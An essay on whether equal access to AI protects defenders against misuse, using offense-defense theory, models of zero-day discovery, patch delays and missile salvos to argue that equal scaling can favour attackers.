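# Why equal AI capability may not protect defenders when offense scales better

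## The claim that equal access to AI protects defenders

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance to break into computers, run frauds or help build a weapon. Writers on AI risk usually treat it separately from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. A common reason for worrying less about misuse is that police forces, software firms, hospitals and armies will also have powerful AI and can use it for protection.

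How much equal access to AI protects defenders depends on what happens to a conflict when both sides grow stronger. Offense-defense theory, a branch of international relations, studies this kind of question. Political scientists developed it from the 1970s onward to explain arms races and the outbreak of wars. According to the theory, when attacking is easier, states feel more threatened by their neighbors and have more reason to strike preventively. Later writers applied these ideas to hacking, biological weapons and AI.

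### The argument and its premises

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a version of this claim in 2024 while defending AI models that anyone may download and run. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he wrote, as TIME reported, "governments and institutions with more compute resources will be able to check bad actors" who have less processing power. In August 2026 he extended the claim to AI far beyond human ability, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that one person with sole possession of a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone has the system, computers will be safer than they are today because people will use it to harden and update them.

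Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A misaligned AI might face no equal. A human misuser does face equals, because other people can use AI too.
2. Defenders have AI at least as capable as the attackers' AI, and it does what the defenders ask of it.
3. Defenders have at least as much money, compute and staff to put behind it.
4. When defenders match attackers in AI capability and in resources, they stay at least as safe as they were before either side had AI.
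5. Before AI, defenders kept deliberate harm within limits that societies could survive.

Therefore human misuse of AI will stay within such limits too.

Premise 2 amounts to symmetric access or better. Access is symmetric when attackers and defenders can use AI of the same capability.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues more carefully in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the damage a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and probably biological and chemical ones. Two hundred years ago a state with these weapons might have ruled the world, but today North Korea is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger. In his account, societies already spend some of their resources on crime and aggression, some on preventing them, and most on neither. Order holds because the share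 spent on prevention outweighs the share spent on harm. AI amplifies both shares, and the present balance should survive as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'.

Barak has other reasons for confidence. The difficulty of an attack may grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones. It is also not clear that attackers lack intelligence more than defenders do. Defenders could have used more of it before Pearl Harbor and September 11. Whether an attacker needs to succeed only once also depends partly on how the defense is designed. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from a chatbot has to get past its refusals only once, but if the provider also monitors for suspicious use, that person has to avoid detection on every query.

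Richard Socher, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, makes an even bolder version of the claim in *AI Safety Paradox*. Suppose a system has a large but finite number of attack points, and finding and closing each one costs c, most of which is the cost of intelligence. A defender with budget B can then close B/c of them. As AI drives c toward zero, B/c eventually exceeds the total number of points, and nothing remains to attack. Socher says the argument fails if the number of possible attacks is infinite, or if attackers can cut their costs and defenders cannot. Even when neither is true, the argument applies only to the end of the process. While c is falling and B/c is still below the total, some points stay open, and attackers can afford to try more of them than before.

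Critics can dispute several of the premises. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist whom TIME quotes in reply to Zuckerberg, objects that large actors are not all benevolent. This challenges the assumption that the party with the most compute will use it to defend people. The objection is serious for governments and companies, but it matters less for criminals and terrorists, because the better-resourced side is usually the one trying to prevent the harm. The argument about criminals and terrorists depends mainly on the fourth premise, that equal capability yields equal protection, which can sound like a truism.

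The claim may owe part of its appeal to a related observation that is sound. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short essay, tentatively proposes that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. Hackers and security engineers, for example, both have to understand how a system works and look for its weak points. If the thesis is right, a weak AI cannot hold off a strong one, and defense comes close to requiring equal capability. But equal capability does not guarantee a successful defense. The essay points out that the attacker has to show that a vulnerability exists, while the defender has to make sure that none does, and these tasks can take very different amounts of work even if they require the same skill. The difference does not always favor the attacker, since programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that software is free of whole categories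 of flaws without hunting for the flaws one at a time.

The premise that equal access protects defenders leaves out the attacker's choice of where to attack, as Zuckerberg's own analogy shows. In Meta's essay, he argues that courts would become less fair if one litigant had a superhuman lawyer, and fairer if everyone had one. This is plausible for courts because opposing lawyers argue about the same facts before the same judge, and each can answer whatever the other puts forward. But a burglar can choose which window to enter, so a householder has to protect all of them.

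### What the offense-defense balance measures

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it. This balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a pair of actors. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) therefore prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance. When historians describe how "the" balance shifted over the centuries, they mostly mean the balance for European states trying to seize one another's territory.

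*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* gives an invented example in which the balance changes with the attacker's goal and the defender's geography, even though the army and its weapons stay the same. To take half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland must spend three times as much on the attack as Nationplace spends on stopping it. If Countryland wants all of the territory, the ratio drops to one to one, because Nationplace's small population has to spread out to defend it. A third country, Stateground, is so exposed that Countryland could invade it for half of what Stateground would need to spend on defense.

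The essay then has Countryland build border walls, which hold off Nationplace. But Stateground has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls now reduce that risk. The same walls help Countryland defend against one rival and help another rival attack it. Similarly, the claim that "AI favors defense" can't be checked unless it specifies the conflict. A criminal gang locking up a clinic's files and an intelligence service reading a ministry's mail may both use AI to break into computers, but the balance between offense and defense can differ in the two cases.

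Scholars have usually measured the offense-defense balance by comparing costs. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that the attacker needs for victory. If a state must spend $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that spends $1 million on its defense, the balance is 3:1. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed a similar ratio, the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Under either definition, a higher ratio favors the defender.

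Neither ratio measures the benefit of moving first. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article is the starting point for much of this literature, combined how far each side's investment goes with the advantage of opening the conflict. Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. The separation is useful for AI. A criminal who gets a new model a month before software companies have used it to repair their products has a head start, and the remedy is to change who gets the model when. Meta, for example, proposes that AI companies share partly trained models with the government so that it can begin repairs early. Such a head start could help defenders a great deal, but it would do so by making access temporarily unequal. The offense-defense balance concerns whether defenders would be safe if everyone got the model on the same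 day.

Misuse is also simpler than war in one respect, because it is clear from the start who is attacking whom. Either of two rival states may attack, and a state with good defenses may still prefer to strike, so the balance between offense and defense has to be considered in both directions. A ransomware gang does not have to choose between attacking its victims and defending against them, so only one direction matters.

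### When both sides invest more

People who describe a conflict by one constant cost ratio assume, usually without noticing, that its size makes no difference. This weakness matters a great deal for the equal-defenders argument. Under Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio, if $3 million of offense is just enough to overcome $1 million of defense, then $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million, and $3 billion to overcome $1 billion. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid the assumption by tying their ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, so it can be 3:1 at one level of spending and something else at another. Garfinkel and Dafoe remark that Glaser and Kaufmann do not highlight this point.

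A border wall shows why size might matter. Suppose a country has a 100-kilometer border and a wall costs $1 million per kilometer. With $50 million, the country can wall off half the border, but an invader will march through the other half. With $100 million, it can close the whole border, and the invader has to find a way over or through the wall. The second $50 million therefore buys far more safety than the first.

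Now suppose the invader's budget grows at the same pace as the defender's, and that marching through a gap costs $10 million while breaching a finished wall costs $150 million. With equal budgets of $50 million the invasion succeeds easily, but with equal budgets of $100 million it fails.

Garfinkel and Dafoe see a similar effect in the fall of France in 1940. The Maginot Line fortified part of France's eastern border but did not extend along the border with Belgium. Cost was a significant reason, and the German plan exploited the gap. They think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. This is a guess, but the reasoning is the same as for the wall.

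The point can be stated generally with a contest success function, a tool borrowed from economics. The function F(A, D) gives the success an attacker can expect when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success can be measured in whatever way suits the case, such as territory taken, machines broken into, or the probability of a single event, which is the natural choice when one successful attack causes the loss that matters. Unlike the older definitions, this one allows for degrees of victory. Investment can be money or a measure of capability, such as armored divisions or the number of software flaws a team can find.

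If the attacker always invests r times as much as the defender, the attacker's success is F(rD, D). The question is how this value changes as D increases, which raises both sides' investments while keeping their ratio fixed.

- If it rises, the conflict shows offensive scaling: the attacker does better as both sides' investments grow in a fixed ratio.
- If it falls, the conflict shows defensive scaling: the defender does better.
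- If it rises at first and falls beyond some level, the conflict shows OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive.

A fourth possibility is that scaling both sides equally changes nothing. Economists often model contests with the formula F(A, D) = A/(A + D), in which only the ratio of A to D matters. Two equal sides then give the attacker a success rate of one half, whether each has spent a thousand dollars or a billion. If every conflict followed this formula, premise 4 would be true, and the equal-defenders argument looks obvious to someone who assumes that they all do. The wall example does not follow it, and whether another conflict does is an empirical question.

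Garfinkel and Dafoe work out a ground invasion in enough detail to show OD-scaling in numbers. An army faces a front with ten points where it could strike. The defenders cannot tell where the blow will fall, so they spread themselves evenly. The attackers mass at as many points as they can fill, up to one unit of force at each, beyond which troops only get in one another's way. Defenders fight from cover, and every unit of them costs the attackers two. Whatever force the attackers have left at a point breaks through. With equal armies, the formula gives these results:

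| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers lost at each point they strike | Total force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The armies are equal in every row. Doubling both from one unit to two helps the attacker, who can now push through thin defenses at two places, but doubling both again to four helps the defender. At five units each, the defender can stop the largest force the attacker can bring to any one point, so the invasion fails everywhere.

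The ten points make up the target's attack surface, all the places where it can be attacked. At five units the defender has reached saturation, meaning it has covered every point as fully as is useful.

Zuckerberg expects defenders to be richer than attackers. In the invasion model, however, a defender who always has twice the attacker's force can still let more force through in the middle stretch as both armies grow, although the increase is smaller than it would be for a defender with equal force. When the attacker has half a unit of force and the defender has one, a force of 0.3 gets through. Doubling both armies raises this to 0.6. Doubling them again lowers it to 0.4, and it reaches zero once the defender has five units.

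This simple model leaves out reinforcements and treats every stretch of the front as alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions one at a time and found that the basic mechanism survived. They also point to a model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, which likewise predicts that larger forces help the attacker when force levels are low and the defender when they are high. They derive the same pattern for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. The pattern does depend on there being a limited number of points to defend and on defenders having the advantage wherever they are fully in place. Whether these conditions hold depends on the domain, and no amount of AI on either side guarantees them.

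### Why AI makes scale matter

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest counting better tools as larger investments. If a program lets each analyst find ten times as many flaws as before, a team of twenty can do the work of two hundred, so its effective budget has grown tenfold. A new AI model can produce that kind of increase as soon as it is installed, while armies seldom grow so quickly. When attackers and defenders adopt the same program, the contest moves from F(A, D) to F(10A, 10D), and the ratio between their investments stays the same.

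The equal-defenders argument rests on comparing the two sides with each other and finding them level. The theory also compares the contest with the same contest at an earlier, smaller scale. Barak comes close to this point when conceding that the "safe ratios" between defenders' and attackers' resources could change, because AI might amplify the two by different factors. But a safe ratio can change even if the factor is the same for both, as it is in every row of the table above.

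AI does more than multiply existing effort. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative arms races. The first dreadnought battleships were a qualitative change because they were a new form of force, while the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was quantitative. AI will bring both kinds of change. Analyzing how offense and defense scale helps little with qualitative changes, which are very hard to foresee in any case. Most analysts before 1914 missed how far machine guns and barbed wire had already tilted ground warfare toward the defense. Quantitative changes are easier to reason about, and much of what AI offers an attacker or a defender is quantitative: more code read, more messages written, more drones in the air at once.

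The balance between offense and defense also need not move far. Some writers think it has rarely changed in practice, even if the theory allows it to. Scaling effects could be small, or attackers and defenders could already be past the range where growth favors offense. But under the theory, we can't presume that two equal increases cancel out.

### Equal access and equal use

D stands for what the defender actually puts into the contest, which may be less than symmetric access allows. For example, a regional hospital may be free to subscribe to the same model as the gang trying to extort it, but have nobody on staff who knows how to use the model.

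Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as broadly neutral between attack and defense, and look for the asymmetry in how people use it. High costs, language barriers, limited technical skill and poor internet connections can all keep a population from using AI to protect itself, even though people elsewhere can still use AI to attack it. Defense also tends to need more coordination, because one person can exploit a known weakness alone, while protecting against the attack may require several organizations to change their systems. The paper is a taxonomy without measurements, so it gives reasons to expect a gap between access and use but doesn't show how wide the gap is.

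Sometimes a defense is possible but nobody builds it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favors defenses that "armor the sheep", or protect potential victims, over attempts to hunt down every attacker. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one commenter asks why people had not already built one of the proposed defenses. The commenter observes that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down the laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defenses. People may act differently when the threat is more visible, but this precedent is a reason not to assume a defense is in place just because it is possible.

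If both sides adopt a tool that doubles the value of their effort, the contest moves from F(A, D) to F(2A, 2D). If only the attacker adopts it, the contest moves to F(2A, D), which also changes the ratio of attack to defense. In the invasion model, when each side has two units, a force of 1.2 breaks through. That force falls to 0.8 if both armies double and rises to 2.4 if only the attacker's army doubles.

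## A model of the search for unknown software flaws

Attackers and defenders look for software flaws in much the same way and can use the same tools, so the search is a good case for testing what happens when both sides improve equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe built a small model of this search, in which success means acquiring zero-days. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, exploited four zero-days in Windows.

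In the model, the attacker is any one party that wants a zero-day in a particular system. The defender is everyone who wants that system fixed: its developers, their customers, and outside researchers who report what they find. A flaw stops being a zero-day once anyone in this group finds it. This favors the defense because it assumes that the whole group shares its findings and that flaws are fixed immediately.

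### Counting zero-days

Suppose the system contains N flaws and each unit of effort finds one, until none are left. An attacker who invests A units finds min(N, A) flaws, the smaller of N and A, and a defender who invests D units finds min(N, D). Each side finds a random set of flaws, independent of the other's.

A flaw in the attacker's set is a zero-day only if the defender missed it. The chance of that is the share of all flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of zero-days is:

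F(A, D) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If both sides invest x, this becomes x(N − x)/N. As x grows, the attacker finds more flaws, but a smaller share of them remain unknown to the defender. The growing haul matters more at first and the shrinking share matters more later. The balance tips at x = N/2, where the attacker can expect to hold N/4 zero-days. With ten flaws, the figures are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
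|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

This pattern is called OD-scaling. Under it, equal access to a new AI tool that makes everyone five times as productive can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on how much effort both sides started with. If both started at an effort of 1, the tool takes them to 5, and the attacker's expected zero-days rise from 0.9 to 2.5. If they started at 2, it takes them to 10, and the number falls from 1.6 to zero.

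A defender who puts in more effort than the attacker faces fewer zero-days than one who only matches the attacker. If the attacker always has a tenth of the defender's effort, for example, the expected number of zero-days is a tenth of what it would be between equals. But that number still rises until the defender has found half the flaws, and then falls.

### When one flaw is enough

The expected number of zero-days is a sensible measure if each one lets the attacker do a bit more harm. But an attacker who wants to get into a single network once may need only one zero-day, so the relevant measure is the chance of holding at least one.

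Suppose each side finds exactly x of the ten flaws. The attacker has no zero-days only if both sides find the same set. There are 10 possible sets of one flaw, 252 of five, 10 of nine and one of ten. The chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day is therefore 90% when x is 1, 99.6% when x is 5, 90% when x is 9 and zero when x is 10. As x rises from 5 to 9, the expected number of zero-days falls by almost two-thirds, but the chance that the attacker has at least one falls by less than 10 percentage points.

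Larger systems are worse. With 1,000 flaws, the same calculation gives:

| Share of flaws each side has found | Expected zero-days | Chance of holding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 90 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9.9 | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1.0 | 99.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The chance that the attacker holds at least one zero-day also peaks when each side has found half the flaws, but it then falls so slowly that the defender gets no useful relief until the search is almost complete. By then an equally capable attacker has also found nearly every flaw, so it probably has any that the defender has missed. In a one-success domain, where a single successful attack causes the loss that matters, the risk therefore falls noticeably only near full coverage.

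In this model, the defender benefits much more from exceeding the attacker's effort than from matching it. If the defender has found 990 of the 1,000 flaws and the attacker only ten, the chance that the attacker holds a zero-day is just under 10%, compared with near-certainty when their efforts are equal. But this takes 99 times the attacker's effort.

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, made a similar point with an invented case. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian's job is to stop Paddy. The software has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to show up on average. Paddy can manage 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year. Anderson credits Brian with 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's.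 (The stated hours actually imply 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes Brian's position worse.)

Anderson considers what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian's. A better approach is to remove many flaws with one repair. If half the dangerous bugs are of a single type, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) might eliminate them all. Engineers can also make the security-critical part of a system small enough to find every bug in it, although Anderson expected software companies to resist because such a design makes work harder for the developers they want to attract. The last two approaches reduce N, so full coverage takes less work.

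Defenders also benefit when an attack requires several flaws at once. Suppose an attack needs four zero-days, the number Stuxnet used. With ten flaws and an effort of 5 on each side, the attacker has about a 10% chance of holding four that the defender missed. At an effort of 9 the chance is zero, because the defender has missed only one flaw. Layered defenses can therefore bring the turning point back down to a level defenders can reach.

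### Four conditions for OD-scaling

Ground invasions show the same rise and fall as the search for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe trace the pattern to four conditions, which together are sufficient for OD-scaling, though not necessary:

- Local defense superiority: where the defender has covered a point as fully as possible, an attack on that point achieves approximately nothing.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every point that fully.
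- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker's coverage of at least one point is so far ahead of the defender's that an attack there is likely to achieve something.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves approximately nothing if it achieves approximately nothing at every point, and it achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

With no investment, the attacker gains nothing. When both sides invest something, gap exploitation gives the attacker some gain, which counts toward the whole attack because of aggregative success. Once the defender reaches saturation, local defense superiority brings the attacker's gain at every point, and therefore overall, back to about zero.

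In the flaw model, the points are flaws, and a defender covers a flaw by finding it. In the invasion model, the points are places along the front, and defenders who fight from cover can stop the attack with each place only half full. But a software developer has to find all ten flaws, because half-finding one does no good.

The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 illustrate the invasion model. The Allies needed far more troops than the Germans had where they landed. They ran a long deception campaign about where they would land, which forced the Germans to spread out over more possible landing sites. The landings were still a struggle, and congestion on Sword Beach suggests that the Allies were close to the limit of how many troops they could usefully land at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the Germans could have held every site they thought plausible if both sides had had much larger forces.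 If both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might have been unable to land enough troops to achieve anything.

The conditions guarantee that growth eventually favors the defender, but they don't determine how much growth that takes. "Approximately nothing" at each point can also add up to a lot across many points. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of success at each of 1,000 points and tries them all, at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed. In a domain where one success is enough, the defense at each point therefore has to improve as the number of points grows.

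Saturation also depends on what defenders can do about a weakness after finding it. *Offense defense balance* (2025), a set of notes on simple economic models, contrasts weaknesses that defenders can fix with those they can only monitor. Better searching on both sides eventually favors defense if defenders can fix the weaknesses, because these run out, but it favors offense if defenders can only monitor them, because they must spread limited attention over more and more of them. Most software flaws can be fixed, but a factory may have no patch to install for a controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and finding another flaw in it then only gives the staff one more thing to monitor.

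### Rescorla's doubt about defensive bug-hunting

The flaw model implies that defenders should search hard for flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla questioned whether this does any measurable good.

Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw. If the researcher reports it and the developer publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and because many users are slow to install fixes, some of them suffer break-ins. Call the cost of this public exploitation C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no harm at all. But with probability p an attacker finds the same flaw, exploits it secretly at a cost of C_priv, and eventually the flaw becomes public anyway. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if:

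p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation does half as much harm as public exploitation, p has to be above two-thirds. Rescorla thought it was usually far lower.

To estimate p, Rescorla took flaws from a US government index as of May 2003 and worked out when each had entered the software, which left 1,391 usable cases. If searchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should find them more slowly as a program ages. Rescorla found no reliable fall in the discovery rate in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped the flaws by the year they first appeared, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even an analysis that exaggerated the decline gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years, and the data were also consistent with no decline.

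Rescorla acknowledges that nobody had recorded how much effort went into searching, so a steady rate of discovery could also mean that people were searching harder for a dwindling number of flaws.

Later evidence on rediscovery mostly agreed with Rescorla. The think tank RAND studied a collection of zero-days that their owners had kept secret. It found that other people discovered 5.7% of the flaws per year and that a zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average (Herr and Ablon, 2017, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*). CyberScoop reported that others had found only 40% even after 14 years.

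Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that their model agrees with Rescorla when investment is low. In their formula, each further flaw the defender finds removes A/N from the attacker's expected number of zero-days. If the attacker has found ten of 1,000 flaws, the defender has to find 100 to deprive the attacker of one zero-day, an effect that would be very hard to detect in Rescorla's data. If the attacker has found 500, the defender needs to find only two. An AI tool that helps attackers find more flaws therefore also makes defensive searching more worthwhile.

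The RAND figure gives a rough idea of where human searchers stood on the curve. If defenders find 5.7% of an attacker's flaws in a year, in the model they have found about 5.7% of all the flaws. Doubling both sides' efforts from that point would raise the attacker's expected zero-days by almost 90%. Rescorla was probably right about the software of the time, but the model gives no reason to extend his conclusion to searches that find most of the flaws.

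### When both sides find the same flaws

The model's most questionable assumption is that the attacker and defender find random, independent sets of flaws. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender will already have fixed much of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed this assumption and found that more overlap favors the defender.

*Offense defense balance* includes a model in which some flaws are easier to find than others and everyone finds them in the same order. The attacker wins only by searching further than the defender has. If both search equally far, the attacker has no zero-days, whether each side has found ten flaws or ten thousand. Equal capability therefore protects the defender when the flaws each side finds overlap completely.

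Partial overlap between the flaws each side finds is less reassuring. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 500. If the two sets are independent, the attacker can expect to have 250 zero-days. If both sides find the same 475 flaws and each finds another 25 at random from the rest, the expected number falls to about 24. That is about a tenth as many, but an attacker who needs only one zero-day is still almost certain to have it.

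Long before AI could search for flaws, people disagreed about how much different searchers' findings overlap. Rescorla's analysis assumed that any remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next, because different researchers look at different parts of a program. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a cryptography mailing list in June 2004 that experience showed the opposite. Rescorla (2004), replying under the title *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, called it an open question that nobody had studied enough. In a message from the same thread quoted by Simon (2004), Rescorla asked why obvious errors survive for years in popular programs if two people checking the same code will find the same bugs. One possible answer is that hardly anyone was checking. Another, suggested by Rescorla's paper, is that people often rediscover a few obvious flaws but rarely rediscover the many others.

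AI tools appear to have increased the overlap well above 5.7% a year. *Security bugs*, a page in the documentation of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public. The kernel's security team has found that several researchers regularly find the same bug with AI at about the same time, often on the same day. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the kernel developer Greg KH (2026) reports that different groups send in the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimized tools might find more of the same flaws than people working in their own ways.

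But duplicate reports can also arise because many people are searching, even if they search differently. Suppose 100 teams each find ten of 1,000 flaws at random. Any two teams share an average of only 0.1 flaws, yet there is a 63% chance that a flaw found by one team has also been found by at least one other. The same-day timing suggests that the tools search in similar ways, since chance alone would spread the duplicates over more time. Neither report gives the share of AI-found flaws that only one person finds, and reports to the kernel team would not include flaws found only by an attacker.

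Attackers also have a reason to search differently from defenders. An attacker with the same AI model can run the obvious search first, assume that the defenders will fix whatever it finds, and spend the rest of the budget on less obvious approaches. Defenders can try those too, but they don't know which ones the attacker has chosen.

The 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that severe vulnerabilities tend to be superficial, and that people can often spot them easily once they are reading the right source code. If so, overlap should be greatest among the most harmful flaws, which would help defenders. The essay predicts that AI will favor defense in the long run, after a period in which slow updates and old systems leave people badly exposed.

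### New code and harder flaws

The model also treats N as fixed, although each new release can add flaws. Suppose a program gains 100 new flaws a year, and each year defenders find a constant share s of all the flaws present. The number left after each year's search settles at 100(1 − s)/s. That is 100 flaws if defenders find half each year, about 11 if they find 90%, and about one if they find 99%. To leave none, they have to find every new flaw before release. For Garfinkel and Dafoe, the long-run advantage for defense therefore depends on whether defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones.

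The model also makes the simplifying assumption that the last flaw takes no more effort to find than the first. If each unit of effort instead finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws, the search gets steadily slower. The rise and fall still occur, as Garfinkel and Dafoe also found when they allowed for diminishing returns, but the fall takes much longer. In the original model, 1,000 units of effort on each side are enough to clear out 1,000 flaws. With the slowdown, it takes about 9,200 units on each side just to bring the attacker's chance of holding a zero-day below 10%.

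How fast the returns diminish depends on the searcher. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a formula in which the rate of discovery after t weeks is C × t^(−α). C is roughly the starting rate, and α measures how quickly discoveries become harder. They compared two kinds of searcher:

- Simple fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of slightly altered inputs to see what makes it crash, start fast, at about 85 flaws a week, but have an α between 2 and 4. When α is above 1, the total has a ceiling. With α at 3, a fuzzer would find about 43 flaws however long it ran.
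- People competing for rewards in a bug bounty program start at only about six flaws a week, but as a group they have an α of about 0.4. When α is below 1, the formula has no ceiling. It gives about 100 flaws in the first year and more than 400 over ten years.

The number of flaws is finite, so even the human searchers must slow down eventually, but Lohn and Jackson saw no sign of a slowdown yet. They conclude that a fast, unimaginative tool may be better for cleaning up software before release, because it quickly finds all the flaws it can. A more creative tool keeps finding new flaws for years, which leaves more for defenders to manage and attackers to exploit.

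A search may stop finding flaws because the tool has reached its limits, even though many flaws remain. One version of Anthropic's Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, and a later one, Claude Mythos Preview, helped find 271, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). If defenders had stopped after the first search, anyone with the later model could have found many more. The defenders would have needed the later model too, and would have had to either use it first or find the same flaws with it.

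### Fixes that arrive late

The model covers a single round, in which each side searches once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. Even if they are right, a defender who scales up from a small effort to full coverage has to pass through the middle of the curve. If two equal sides gradually go from finding one flaw in ten to finding all ten, they pass through a point where the attacker holds two or three zero-days. In a domain where the attacker needs only one success, the defender may lose at that point.

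The model also treats finding a flaw and fixing it as one event. In practice, the defender still has to confirm the flaw, repair it, test and release the repair, and get users to install it. Lohn and Jackson estimate from earlier studies that for about half of all vulnerabilities, half of the affected systems have installed the fix within about 100 days. Faster tools can make this delay more harmful. In a simulation that CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* summarizes, attackers write exploits and defenders write fixes instantly, but users take as long as before to install the fixes. After 100 days, 30% more systems are exposed than without the new tools.

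In the flaw model, the effect of equal effort also depends on how many fixes users install. Suppose they have installed only a share u of the fixes for the flaws that defenders have found. With equal effort x, the expected number of flaws that an attacker can use against a typical machine is then x(N − ux)/N. If users install every fix, this is the original formula, and further increases in effort favor defense once x passes N/2. If they install three-quarters of the fixes, that point moves to two-thirds of N. If they install half or fewer, the attacker keeps gaining until both sides have found every flaw. With ten flaws and half the fixes installed, the attacker can use an average of 0.95 flaws at an effort of 1, 3.75 at an effort of 5, and 5 at an effort of 10.

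## Missile salvos and drone swarms

A defender who keeps searching for software flaws can eventually find them all, but every additional missile an attacker fires needs its own interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think missile defense probably shows purely offensive scaling, meaning that the more both sides fire, the more missiles hit.

### The salvo model

Their example, which uses a model from Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress's book *Combat Modeling*, is a warship protected only by surface-to-air missiles. The attacker fires A missiles at once, and the defender fires D interceptors, divided evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target and no chance of hitting any other missile. Each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship.

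A missile survives only if all of its D/A interceptors miss, which has a probability of (1 − P)^(D/A). The expected number of hits is therefore:

F(A, D) = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets through has a 50% chance of hitting the ship. If 10 interceptors meet 10 missiles, on average two missiles get through and one hits. If 100 interceptors meet 100 missiles, on average 20 get through and 10 hit. The defense stops 80% of the missiles in both cases, but the ship takes ten times as many hits in the larger battle.

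| Missiles and interceptors | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit | Interceptors needed to keep expected hits at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of each | 1 | 65% | 10 |
| 100 of each | 10 | over 99.99% | about 243 |
| 1,000 of each | 100 | almost 100% | about 3,861 |

The last column treats D/A as continuous. In practice the defender can't fire 2.43 interceptors at a missile, so it fires two at some and three at others, and needs about 263 interceptors against a hundred missiles. Either way, the defender needs more interceptors per missile as the attack grows. A ship with three interceptors for every missile is much safer than a ship with one, but it still takes ten times as many hits when both sides fire ten times as much.

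Equal growth in both arsenals is bad for the defender only if the extra missiles converge on the same target. If both arsenals grow tenfold and the defender also has ten times as many ships to share the attack, each ship is in as much danger as before. But the number of cities and power stations does not grow with the arsenals, so each one can face a larger attack.

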